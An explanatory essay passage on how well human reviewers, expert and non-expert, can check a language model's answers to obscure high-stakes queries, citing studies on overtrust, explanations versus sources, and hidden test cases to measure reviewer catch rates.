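People without expertise can check an answer well if they have the correct one to compare it with. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the paper's authors graded a model's answers to legal questions using the official answers and the relevant documents. They agreed closely, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and the paper reports that the task did not need specialist legal knowledge. But a reviewer of a live obscure query usually has no official answer.

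Without an independent check, people tend to rely on what they already know. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on familiar subjects. One said a wrong answer sometimes felt like "a weird way to say it". Wording is a poor test when wrong answers read as fluently as right ones.

People who know little about a subject may also check a model's answers less. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said that how much they checked depended on the consequences of an error, and 11% said they never checked. When people did not check, it seemed to be mostly because they knew little about the subject. People may therefore fail to check an answer about an obscure subject even when the stakes would otherwise prompt them to.

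Showing reviewers the model's explanation may make them more likely to accept its wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several other studies in which explanations increased agreement with an AI whether or not it was right. A system that defers an obscure case should therefore give the reviewer documents to check, not just the model's reasoning. For the most obscure subjects, though, there may be no usable documents.

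Even specialists, the obvious reviewers for high-stakes cases, make mistakes. *DeepFact* (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports, with an emphasis on high-stakes claims. It hid claims whose accuracy was already known among the others, including real sentences with errors inserted. It concluded that unassisted experts were unreliable at checking claims.

Hidden test cases of this kind would let a developer measure how often its reviewers catch errors. In the hypothetical service, the model errs on 30% of rare high-stakes queries. If reviewers catch only 60% of those errors and never reject a right answer, they will report an error rate of 18%. A developer that knows the 60% catch rate from hidden cases can correct the estimate, since 18% ÷ 0.6 = 30%. The uncaught errors will still reach users. If reviewers corrected every error they caught, each check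 on a rare query would prevent 18 units of harm on average, compared with at most 0.02 for a routine query, so reviewers should still check rare queries first.
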